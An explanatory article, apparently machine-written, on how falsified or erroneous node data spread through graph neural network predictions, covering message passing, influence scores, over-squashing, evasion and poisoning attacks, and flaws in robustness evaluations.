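# How manipulated or erroneous nodes affect other predictions in graph neural networks

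## How a graph neural network uses a node's neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of entities (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a payment network, for example, each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that have exchanged money. Each account has a feature vector, a list of numbers such as its age in days, its average payment and the number of countries it pays into. Investigators have labelled some of the accounts "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Node classification is the task of predicting the labels of the rest.

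An ordinary classifier classifies each account using only that account's features. A GNN also uses the features of neighbouring accounts, which helps when a fraudster's own record looks harmless but its trading partners' records look suspicious. However, an error in one account's record can then change the predictions for its neighbours, even if their own records have not changed.

The wrong record may come from a manipulated node, whose features, label or links someone falsified on purpose, or from an erroneous node, whose data are unintentionally wrong. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, gives an example of each: fraudsters create fake connections to disguise themselves from a credit-scoring system, and gene-interaction networks contain spurious edges because of how biologists construct them.

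### Message passing and the common layers

Nearly all GNNs compute their predictions by message passing, a repeated step in which the network updates each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models were versions of this one scheme. Write $h_v^{(0)}$ for the features of node $v$, $N(v)$ for its neighbours and $e_{uv}$ for any data on the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the amount of a payment. Layer $l$ of the network then computes

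$$m_v^{(l)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{\,\text{MSG}(h_v^{(l-1)}, h_u^{(l-1)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\,\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(l-1)},\, m_v^{(l)}\right)$$

MSG forms one message per neighbour, AGGREGATE combines the messages into a single vector, and UPDATE merges that vector with the node's own. After the last layer, a final function turns each node's vector into a predicted label. Neighbours have no natural order, so AGGREGATE must give the same result for any ordering and is usually a sum, mean or maximum. All nodes share the same three functions, so one trained model can run on a graph of any size.

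The mean is the easiest aggregator to follow. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, write a layer of this kind as

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_l \cdot \frac{1}{\deg(v)} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Here $W_l$ is a matrix of trained weights and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum includes $v$ itself because, by convention, each node has a self-loop, which is an edge to itself. The degree $\deg(v)$ counts this self-loop, so it is the number of neighbours plus one.

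The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, differs only in how it weights the terms:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_l \cdot \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\deg(u)}}\, h_u^{(l-1)}\right)$$

In a GCN layer, a neighbour's weight depends on its own degree as well as the node's, so a neighbour with few links gets a larger weight than a hub with thousands. Kipf and Welling count the self-loop in both degrees, but Xu and colleagues print the same formula with degrees that leave it out, so numbers checked by hand may not match. Bahi (2026), in the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls the GCN layer the field's most used equation.

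Three other designs recur in the literature on robustness:

- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds up the neighbours' vectors without dividing by their number.
- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns the weights, by computing a score for each neighbour from the two nodes' vectors and scaling the scores so that they add up to one.
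- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, aggregates over a random sample of neighbours and places the result alongside the node's own vector instead of averaging the two together.

The choice of aggregator determines what information about a neighbourhood is kept. Suppose each trading partner's record is 1 if the partner is suspicious and 0 otherwise, and compare an account with one suspicious partner out of two to an account with ten out of twenty. The mean is 0.5 for both accounts, while the sum is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The maximum is 1 for both, and would still be 1 if only one of the twenty partners were suspicious.

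### A five-node example

A small example graph has nodes A, B, C, D and E and edges A-B, B-C, B-D, C-D and D-E, plus a self-loop on every node. Each node holds one number, a suspicion score that starts at 0. For each node, the layer outputs the plain mean of the node's own score and its neighbours' scores, with no trained weights. The system flags any node whose output exceeds 0.9.

With every score at 0, every mean is 0 and the system flags nobody. Now change A's number to 4 and leave the other four records alone. One layer gives:

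| Node | Nodes in its mean | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | (4 + 0) / 2 | 2 |
| B | A, B, C, D | (4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 1 |
| C | B, C, D | (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0 |
| D | B, C, D, E | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 0 |
| E | D, E | (0 + 0) / 2 | 0 |

The system flags B, although B's own score is still 0. GCN weights would change the size of the effect but not its direction. Counting self-loops, A has degree 2 and B has degree 4, so A's number would have a weight of 1/√8 (about 0.35) in B's sum instead of 0.25, and B's output would rise to about 1.41.

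The values of C, D and E do not change, because A is not among their neighbours. In a second layer, C and D average over B's new value, which already includes A's, and a third layer passes this on to E. A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose data can affect its prediction through message passing. In a network of $k$ layers, these are the nodes within $k$ steps. In a two-layer version of the example, changing A's value therefore cannot affect the output at E. The receptive field does not determine how strongly A affects the nodes it does reach.

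In practice, receptive fields are only a few steps deep. In the jumping-knowledge paper, Xu and colleagues note that GCNs work best with two layers and that deeper versions do worse despite having access to more information. Sampling can narrow the field further. Hamilton and colleagues ran GraphSAGE with two layers, sampling 25 neighbours at one layer and 10 at the other, so at most 250 nodes two steps away enter each computation.

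### Why the neighbours help

Averaging over neighbours makes sense if they tend to resemble the node. If most of an account's partners belong to the same class as the account, the mean of their records indicates that class more reliably than one noisy record. The tendency of connected nodes to share a label or have similar features is called homophily, and its opposite is called heterophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures homophily with the edge homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) calls a graph highly homophilous when this ratio is 0.5 or more.

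A single ratio for a whole graph hides differences between nodes. Suppose A is the only fraudulent account in the five-node example. Four of the five edges (ignoring self-loops) join honest accounts, so the ratio is 0.8. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a local ratio for each node, the share of its neighbours that belong to its own class. This is 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1 for the other three. The paper reports that local ratios vary widely within many real graphs. The average of the local ratios is called node homophily, which is 0.73 in the example. *Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Heterophily* (2022), a survey, lists five measures and describes the edge and node versions as still the popular ones.

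On a suitable graph, using neighbours makes predictions much more accurate. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) compared a GCN with a plain neural network that used only each paper's own features, on the task of assigning computer science papers to 40 subject areas. The plain network got 55.5% right and the GCN 71.7%, so an operator who removed the neighbours' influence altogether would lose about sixteen percentage points. Using neighbours looks less worthwhile on heterophilous graphs because, as Bahi points out, the GCN's fixed averaging inevitably mixes vectors from different classes. This also happens to the vector of a fraudster who trades mostly with honest shops, even in a graph whose overall homophily ratio is high.

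### Training, and when the bad data arrive

The explanation so far has treated the trained weights as fixed. Training sets them by comparing the network's predictions with the known labels and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The amount of the graph used in training depends on the setting.

In the transductive setting, the training graph already contains the test nodes, with their features and edges, and lacks only their labels. Kipf and Welling trained this way, using 20 labelled papers per class and the feature vectors of all papers. The prediction for a labelled paper depends on its whole receptive field, so the features of unlabelled neighbours affect the training error and, through it, the weights.

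In the inductive setting, the model must classify nodes or entire graphs that were absent during training. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this setting because production systems work on evolving graphs that constantly gain unseen nodes, such as new Reddit posts or YouTube users. A payment network that opens accounts every day is another example.

There are correspondingly two moments at which bad data can enter. Evasion means changing the graph after training, when the model makes its predictions. Poisoning means changing the graph or its labels before training, so that the model itself comes out different. Günnemann writes poisoning as an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

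$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} O\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L\left(f_\theta(\hat G)\right)$$

$G$ is the true graph, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of altered graphs within the attacker's budget, for instance those that differ from $G$ in at most ten edges. $O$ measures the attacker's success, for example as the probability the model assigns to a wrong class for one chosen target node. The inner part trains the model as usual, with loss $L$, on the altered graph $\hat G$. For evasion, $\theta^*$ is fixed by earlier training, so only the outer part remains. Poisoning is much harder to compute because every candidate graph requires a new round of training.

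Setting A to 4 in the five-node example was evasion, because the example has no trained weights to poison. In a two-layer network, A is outside E's receptive field, so changing A cannot affect E's prediction while the weights stay fixed. But a change at A that alters the shared weights can alter predictions anywhere.

Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural scenario for transductive learning, where there is no future test data to tamper with. But any combination of setting and attack is possible, and researchers do study evasion on transductive benchmarks. He also points out that an "attack" need not involve an attacker, since the same mathematics describes the worst that an accident could do.

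### The benchmark graphs

Much of the experimental evidence comes from four citation networks, in which each node is a paper, each edge a citation and each label a subject area. Veličković and colleagues report the sizes below for the first three, and Hu and colleagues report the size of ogbn-arxiv, which covers computer science papers on the arXiv preprint server.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Labelled training nodes |
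|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 54% of all nodes |

The three older datasets use random splits, whereas ogbn-arxiv trains on papers up to 2017 and tests on papers from 2019 onwards, which is closer to how people would use such a model. The older datasets also have flaws. Hu and colleagues cite an audit which found that 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of CiteSeer's leaked information between features and labels, and that 1% and 5%, respectively, were duplicates.

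## How far and how strongly a changed node is felt

A changed node's reach is the set of nodes whose predictions it can alter, and its strength is how much it alters each of them. In an ordinary message-passing network, the number of layers sets the maximum reach. Strength depends on the graph's structure, the aggregator and the trained weights. The weights stay fixed in what follows, as in an evasion attack.

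### The limit of k steps

Each layer passes information across one edge, so a node's receptive field in a $k$-layer network includes only nodes within $k$ steps. Changes farther away cannot affect its prediction, whatever the weights or the aggregator. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a lemma and uses it to narrow the search for nodes that a manipulated record has affected.

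*Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) gives the conditions for this limit. At most $k$ operations in a row may pass information across an edge, and every other operation must work on each node separately. Rescaling all vectors by a graph-wide average would break the second condition. Steps must also be counted on the graph given to the model, so if someone adds a false edge between two distant accounts, they are one step apart.

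Many nodes can lie within a few steps of a changed node. If every node has 20 neighbours and the neighbourhoods do not overlap, 400 other nodes lie within two steps and 7,620 within three.

### Two and three layers of the five-node example

In the five-node example (edges A-B, B-C, B-D, C-D and D-E), each layer again takes plain means and the system flags any output above 0.9. This time the change is 8 instead of 4, to make up for a second round of averaging that weakens it.

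| Change | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raised by 8, one layer | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A raised by 8, two layers | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A raised by 8, three layers | 2.25 | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| B raised by 8, two layers | 3.0 | 2.67 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 1.0 |

With two layers, raising A gets B flagged, although B's own data are unchanged. The change now also reaches C and D. C, for instance, averages the one-layer values of B, C and D, which gives (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67. E is three steps from A, so it stays at exactly 0 until the third layer, when its value becomes 0.25.

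Raising B by the same amount causes all five nodes to be flagged. B is at most two steps from every other node and has three neighbours, while A has one. A ends up with a higher output than B itself (3.0 against 2.67) because A averages over two nodes and B over four.

### The influence score

In a trained network each node has many features and the layers include weights and ReLUs, so comparing single outputs is no longer enough. Xu and colleagues measure strength with the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the rate at which each number in $x$'s final vector changes with each input feature of $y$. The influence score of $y$ on $x$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

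$$I(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial h_{x,i}^{(k)}}{\partial h_{y,j}^{(0)}} \right|$$

Dividing the influence score $I(x,y)$ by its total over all possible senders gives the influence distribution, $I_x(y) = I(x,y) / \sum_z I(x,z)$, which is the share of $x$'s sensitivity that is due to $y$. In the example, every node holds one number and the layers are linear, so the score is the output divided by 8, and A's two-layer influence on B is 1.5/8 = 0.1875.

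Xu and colleagues' main theorem is that in a $k$-layer GCN with mean aggregation, the influence distribution of $x$ equals, in expectation, the distribution of a $k$-step random walk that starts at $x$. At each step, the walk is equally likely to stay put or move to any given neighbour. The walk runs in the opposite direction to the influence, from the node that receives it to the node that sends it.

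The example confirms this. A two-step walk from B can end at A in two ways. It can go to A and stay there, with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125, or stay at B and then go to A, with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625. The total probability is 0.1875.

The proof applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Each layer contributes a factor of one over the degree, a weight matrix and a set of ReLU switches, which pass a signal on where the input is positive and block it elsewhere. Working back to the input produces one term for every path of $k$ steps from $x$ to $y$. Xu and colleagues then assume that all paths through the network's units are active with the same probability $\rho$, which gives

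$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}}\right] = \rho \cdot W_k \cdots W_1 \cdot \sum_{p} \prod_{l=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\deg(v_p^{l})}$$

Here $p$ runs over the paths and $v_p^l$ is the node from which the walk takes a step. The sum is the probability that the random walk ends at $y$. The factors in front of the sum are the same for every $y$, so they cancel in the distribution.

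Xu and colleagues concede that their assumptions, including equal probability, are somewhat simplifying. Whether a ReLU is on depends on the features, and neighbours often have similar features, so nearby paths probably open and close together. Their evidence that the result holds in practice is a visual comparison, in which heat maps of influence in trained GCNs look much like those of random walks. The proof also does not match the definition of the influence score, because it averages signed derivatives, which can cancel, while the score adds absolute values.

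A derivative also describes only the effect of a small change, and a large falsification can switch ReLUs on or off. For features that take only certain values, Bianchi therefore substitutes another permitted value and records how much the output score changes. Similarly, Kolipaka and colleagues invert the features of known bad nodes, run the network again and select the nodes whose outputs changed most.

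### Degree, paths, depth and density

Under mean aggregation, the influences on a node add up to one, so if a node has many neighbours, each has only a small influence on it. After two layers, B's influence on A is 0.375, twice A's influence on B, because A has half B's degree.

The influence leaving a node has no such fixed total. In the two-layer rows of the table, a change of 8 at A moves the five outputs by a total of 5.67, while the same change at B moves them by 10.56. An error in a well-connected node does more damage overall, even if each neighbour receives only a modest share of it.

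GCN weights also depend on the sender's degree, so A has a weight of 0.354 in B's one-layer sum, while D, which has more neighbors, has a weight of 0.25. Xu and colleagues adapt their proof to this case and find that only the two ends of each path change, so the product of degrees along the path includes $1/\sqrt{\deg(x)\deg(y)}$. They describe the difference from the mean as small, especially when the two degrees are close.

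Mean aggregation and a GCN can weight a hub's neighbours very differently. If a hub has degree 1,000 and one of its neighbours has degree 2, the mean gives that neighbour a weight of 0.001, while the GCN gives it 0.022, about 22 times as much. An attacker who can choose where to plant a false record can exploit this difference.

The number of paths between two nodes matters because influence adds up over them. C's two-layer influence on B is 0.21, the sum over three paths: B-B-C, B-C-C and B-D-C. A has only two paths to B because no other node connects them. An extra edge creates new paths, but it also raises the degrees of the two nodes it joins, which weakens the existing paths through them.

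Adding layers spreads a node's influence more widely and usually weakens it near the source. Going from one layer to three lowers A's effect on itself from 4 to 2.25 and its effect on B from 2 to 1.42, while raising E's output from 0 to 0.25. With the earlier change of 4, adding just a second layer would lower B from 1.0 to 0.75, and the system would no longer flag B.

With very many layers, the random walk's position no longer depends on where it started, and each sender's share of influence settles in proportion to its degree. A's share is 2/15, so a change of 8 at A would move every output by 1.07, enough to get all five nodes flagged. The effect is this large only because the graph is tiny. In a network of a million accounts, the same total influence is divided among a million senders, so an ordinary account's share is close to zero.

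How fast this happens depends on where the node sits. Many social networks have a dense core and sparse, tree-like outskirts. An expander is a graph in which every group of nodes has many links to the rest. Xu and colleagues point out that a random walk on an expander becomes almost equally likely to be at any node after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In their Google Plus example, a walk from the core quickly covers almost the whole graph. A walk from the outskirts covers a small fraction until it reaches the core after five steps, then suddenly spreads.

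With the same number of layers, predictions in one part of a graph can depend slightly on almost every node, while predictions in another part depend heavily on a few. In a core of 10,000 accounts with nearly uniform influence, one false record contributes about 0.01% of the influence on each prediction. A hundred false records that all push in the same direction contribute about 1%.

On sparser graphs, most influence stays well inside the $k$-step limit. Bianchi shows that in ordinary diffusion, $T$ averaging steps leave most of the influence within about $\sqrt{T}$ steps of the start, because the random walk keeps doubling back. With sixteen layers, most influence would stay within roughly four steps, and doubling that range would take about four times as many layers. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) defines a network's range as the average distance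 under its influence distribution. For the two-layer example, that average is 0.82 steps, less than half the limit.

### Sums, attention, residual connections and trained weights

This dilution comes entirely from dividing by the number of neighbours. GIN sums messages without dividing, so one node's influence on another grows with the number of paths between them instead of being averaged over them. With plain sums in the two-layer example, raising A by 8 adds 16 at A and B, 8 at C and D, and 0 at E. The change reaches the same nodes as before, but C and D are now far above the threshold. A hub with a thousand neighbours would receive the full change from each of them. Trained weights can scale these numbers down, but they do so equally for all nodes, so they can't replace the division by degree.

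Attention weights still add up to one, but they can differ between neighbours. Xu and colleagues note that this biases the random walk towards some neighbours. If A's weight at B were 0.7 instead of 0.25, a change of 8 at A would change B's first-layer value by 5.6 instead of 2. If the weight were close to zero, the change would barely affect B. The attention scores depend on the features, so a false record can also change its own weight and therefore the weights of the other neighbours. This makes the influence of a GAT neighbour harder to predict from the graph alone.

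Residual connections combine a node's previous vector with its new one, which shifts influence back towards the node itself. Xu and colleagues found that trained GCNs with these connections behave approximately like lazy random walks, which are more likely to stay where they are. Suppose each node in the example takes half of its own previous score and half of the neighbourhood mean. After two layers, raising A by 8 then gives B 1.38, only slightly less than before, but gives C 0.17 instead of 0.67. Xu and colleagues' jumping-knowledge design goes further by combining the outputs of all layers, for instance with max-pooling, so the effective depth can differ from node to node.

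The weight matrices cancel out of the influence distribution but still affect the score. If both layers in the example multiplied their output by 2, every number in the two-layer rows would be four times as large, and a change of 2 at A would have the effect that a change of 8 has now. Two networks can therefore have identical influence distributions but very different sensitivity to the same error. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) derives a link between a GNN's expected robustness and how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal, meaning they preserve a vector's length instead of stretching it.

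### Upper bounds and over-squashing

The random-walk theorem describes an average. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, prove a ceiling instead, which needs no assumption about which ReLUs are on. It applies to the $L_1$ norm of the Jacobian, a close relative of the influence score:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}} \right\|_{L_1} \le (c_\sigma\, w\, p)^k \cdot (S^k)_{xy}$$

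The first factor describes the model, where $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), $w$ is the largest weight and $p$ is the number of entries in each vector. The second factor describes the graph. $S$ is the matrix of weights with which nodes pass messages, including any residual term, and the entry $(S^k)_{xy}$ sums over all paths of $k$ steps between the two nodes. This entry is zero when the nodes are more than $k$ steps apart, so the bound also implies the reach limit. The formula covers GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN with different choices of $S$, but not GAT, because its weights change with the features.

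Di Giovanni and colleagues wanted to explain over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes when a network compresses messages from a rapidly growing neighbourhood into vectors of fixed size. They placed a label at one node and asked a network to reproduce it at another, with as many layers as there were steps between the two. At a distance of ten steps, their formulas give a graph factor of about 0.026 on a ring with extra cross-links, 0.002 on a plain ring and 0.0001 on a clique joined to a path. Accuracy fell off in the same order for GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT.

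They also relate the effect to effective resistance, which treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor. The resistance between two nodes rises with distance and falls with every additional parallel route. In the five-node graph, B and D are connected both directly and through C, so the resistance between them is 2/3 ohm rather than 1. Under the same equal-probability assumption about ReLUs, nodes with high resistance between them exchange little information on average, no matter how many layers the network has.

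Over-squashing offers some protection against bad records, because low sensitivity to distant nodes also limits the effect of their errors. Di Giovanni and colleagues say that this low sensitivity can help when a task depends only on local information. The usual remedies for over-squashing can weaken the protection. Widening the vectors raises the upper limit on sensitivity for every pair of nodes, as Di Giovanni and colleagues point out, and rewiring (adding edges so that messages travel more easily) also makes it easier for errors to spread.

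Remedies for over-squashing may not help much. *Position* (2026), which questions the practical relevance of over-squashing, reports that they did not consistently improve accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a changed node's effect on other nodes one can predict from the graph alone. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) calls topology the dominant driver. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) offers a measure for each pair of nodes that needs only the graph and the number of layers, because it leaves out the non-linearities. An operator could compute it once before training.

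In *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring*, Ribeiro and Souza (2026) study networks that learn a linear map for the messages on each edge. They prove, for one class of these networks, that the sensitivity bound depends on the learned maps as well as on the graph. Training can therefore widen or narrow a bottleneck without changing any edges. The graph alone gives a reasonable first guess at where an error will spread, but confirming it requires measuring the trained model.

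Low influence is only one way that information gets lost. *gLSTM* (2025) distinguishes low sensitivity from saturated storage, where a node's vector is too small to hold everything its neighbours send, and shows that researchers have used "over-squashing" for both. A node with saturated storage may still change strongly in response to a false message, but its vector can't keep that message separate from the true ones.

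### When the k-step limit no longer holds

Some architectures let distant nodes exchange information directly. A graph transformer with dense attention computes a weight for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them, so any node can affect any other in one layer. Another approach is to add a virtual node that is linked to all the real ones. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) explains that a signal then takes two steps to travel between real nodes, because the virtual node must collect it before passing it on.

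If the example includes a virtual node with a starting score of 0, raising A by 8 gives E an output of 0.44 after two layers, instead of 0. The virtual node also lowers B's output from 1.5 to 1.12, because B now averages over one more node. With dense attention and equal weights, all five nodes would output 1.6 after one layer, and the system would flag them all.

With equal weights, a change of 8 in one record would move each output by 8 divided by the number of nodes, which approaches zero as the graph grows. Learned attention weights need not shrink in this way. If a record receives a weight of 0.2 from every node, the same change moves every output by 1.6, regardless of the graph's size. *Spatio-Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that networks with a global component can keep sensitivity above a constant at any distance, while in ordinary message passing it can decay exponentially.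 Any guarantee that relies on the $k$-step limit fails for these global models.

A trained model with global reach may not use it. Bianchi found that models with similar reach used distant information very differently, so the architecture shows only which nodes could be affected. Global reach also seems to be optional on many node-classification tasks. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* cites a comparison in which well-tuned GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models matched or beat recent graph transformers on 17 of 18 datasets. On data like those, an operator could keep the $k$-step limit with little or no loss of accuracy.

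## What differs from learning on independent records

Most standard machine-learning theory assumes that records are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. Write $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for record $i$, with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$. "Identically distributed" means that every record comes from the same probability distribution $P$. "Independent" means that, once you know $P$, seeing some of the records tells you nothing about the others, so their joint probability is a product:

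$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(z_i)$$

The independence assumption covers test records as well as training records. A payment network violates it if fraudsters tend to trade with each other, because one account's label then carries information about its partners' labels. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) points out that most of the usual theoretical tools fail for node predictions.

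The model determines whether a prediction uses one record or several, regardless of whether the records are independent. The plain neural network in the Open Graph Benchmark comparison classified each paper from its own features alone, although citations linked the papers. Conversely, someone could link each of a set of statistically independent records to the records most similar to it and run a GNN on the resulting graph. An error in one record could then affect predictions for others.

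In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of adversarial attacks on GNNs, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) observe that in earlier work an attacker could change a test prediction only by changing that test record. They attribute this to the independence assumption, but strictly speaking, the reason is that the models in that work used only $x_i$ to predict $y_i$.

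### Two channels of harm

Suppose someone slightly changes the features of record $j$, and the operator trains the model on the changed data. By the chain rule, the effect on the prediction $f_i$ for record $i$ has two parts:

$$\frac{d f_i}{d x_j} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{through the inputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{d \theta^*}{d x_j}}_{\text{through the weights}}$$

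For a per-record classifier, the input term is zero unless $i = j$. A false test record therefore harms only its own prediction, and a false training record can harm other predictions only through the trained weights $\theta^*$. In a GNN, the input term can be non-zero for every $j$ in the receptive field of $i$. This influence also occurs during training, and it can come even from unlabelled records, which an ordinary supervised classifier would not use.

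Harm through the weights can reach any prediction, but more training data usually dilutes it. Suppose a per-record system flags accounts that score above 0.9, halfway between the average score of known honest accounts, 0, and that of known fraudsters, 1.8. If there is only one known fraudster and someone falsifies its score to 4, the threshold rises to 2, and the system no longer flags accounts that score between 0.9 and 2. With 100 known fraudsters, the same falsification raises the threshold by only 0.011. Harm through the inputs stays within the receptive field, but adding accounts elsewhere does not dilute it. In the five-node example, A's weight in B's mean is 1/4 regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

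The table compares the averaging layers of the example with a classifier that flags any account whose own score exceeds 0.9. Only A's score changes.

| A's score | Flagged by the per-record classifier | Flagged after one layer | Flagged after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nobody | nobody |
| 4 | A | A, B | A |
| 8 | A | A, B | A, B |

The per-record classifier always flags A and nobody else. The averaging layers can also flag B, but they miss A when its score is 1. Averaging has then corrected the score if it was a typing error, or hidden A if A is a real fraudster. Zügner and colleagues expected that basing predictions on several records might make them more robust, but might also let one manipulated record affect many others. Their example of such manipulation is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account he doesn't control.

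### When the test nodes take part in training

With independent records, researchers keep the test set out of training. In the transductive setting, they hide only the test labels, so the test nodes still influence the weights. This is a legitimate way to measure ordinary accuracy, but it only measures how well the model labels nodes that were in the graph during training, not how well it would label new ones, such as an account opened later.

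The consequences are more serious for evasion attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) examined earlier evaluations of adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on graphs altered by a new attack in every round. All eight earlier studies they list used the transductive setting, in which the model has already seen the clean test nodes during training and only the attacker's changes distinguish the test graph from the training graph.

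A trivial defence against every attack is therefore to store the clean graph during training and run the model on that copy at test time, ignoring any altered graph. The predictions stay the same, with no loss of accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that applying this defence to the most accurate model also minimises the worst-case error that adversarial training tries to minimise. The defence would be useless in practice because it would also ignore legitimate changes to the graph.

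No earlier work had used this trick openly, but some had done something similar by accident. Those methods usually included self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on these "pseudo-labels" as if they were real. The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, and the first model computes their pseudo-labels from the clean graph.

Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training a GCN on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. They then let an attacker change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. They report the same pattern for other architectures, datasets and attack strengths.

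GPRGNN is a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give information from nodes at each distance. In one experiment, after self-training and adversarial training against a very strong attacker, its accuracy on Cora barely changed under severe attacks, while that of a GCN trained in the same way fell rapidly. GPRGNN had learned to match each node's features to its pseudo-label without using the edges.

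An inductive test removes the problem because the test nodes join the graph only after training, so the model cannot have memorised them. Adversarial training still improved robustness in Gosch and colleagues' inductive experiments, so the earlier measurements were more at fault than the defence itself.

This criticism applies to evasion but not to poisoning, where the data are already corrupted when training starts, so the model has no clean copy to memorise. A published robustness figure for evasion means little unless the reader knows whether the training graph included the clean test nodes.

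### When a changed neighbourhood changes the right answer

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where the attacker alters a few pixels and the picture still obviously shows the same thing. The correct label therefore stays the same, and any change in the prediction is an error. On a graph, a changed prediction may be justified. If an account with three honest partners starts trading with four known fraudsters, an investigator should become more suspicious of it, even though its own record has not changed.

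Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, build this possibility into the definition of an attack. They compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, which stands for the right answer given the graph. An altered graph is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if three conditions hold:

- $f$ and $g$ agree on $v$ in the original graph.
- $g$ gives $v$ the same label in the altered graph, so the right answer has not changed.
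- $f$ gives $v$ a different label in the altered graph.

They also define the opposite failure, over-robustness. The model is over-robust at $v$ if its prediction was right on the original graph but stays the same on an altered graph where the right answer has changed. Conventional tests count this as a success.

Applying the definitions requires knowing $g$, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. In this model, each node is randomly assigned to one of two classes with equal probability, and its features are drawn from a normal distribution centred on the average for its class. Each pair of nodes is linked with a probability of 0.63% if their classes match and 0.15% if they differ. With 1,000 nodes, a typical node has about four neighbours, three of them from its own class. Knowing this process makes it possible to calculate any node's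 most likely class. The Bayes classifier, which always picks that class and is at least as accurate on average as any other classifier, serves as $g$.

The researchers varied $K$, the distance between the two classes' average features in standard deviations. For each value of $K$, they made ten training graphs, added a new node to each graph 1,000 times, and linked the new node to extra nodes of the other class. The last three columns below give the percentage of new nodes whose most likely class changed as a result.

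| $K$ | Best accuracy from features alone | Best accuracy from features and edges | 1 edge added | 3 edges added | Degree + 2 edges added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The more a task depends on the edges, the fewer edges it takes to change the correct answer. At $K = 1$, a model that keeps its prediction at every node when three edges are added there is wrong on nearly half of the resulting graphs.

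Budgets in published attacks are often much looser than this. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* calculates that a budget of 5% of edges on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, allows 798 changes, while the average degree is 5.68, so an attacker could replace whole neighbourhoods. When the researchers trained GPRGNN on a small social network against attacks with no limit per node, it learned to ignore the graph almost entirely. Such a model is very robust to false edges but loses the benefit of using neighbours.

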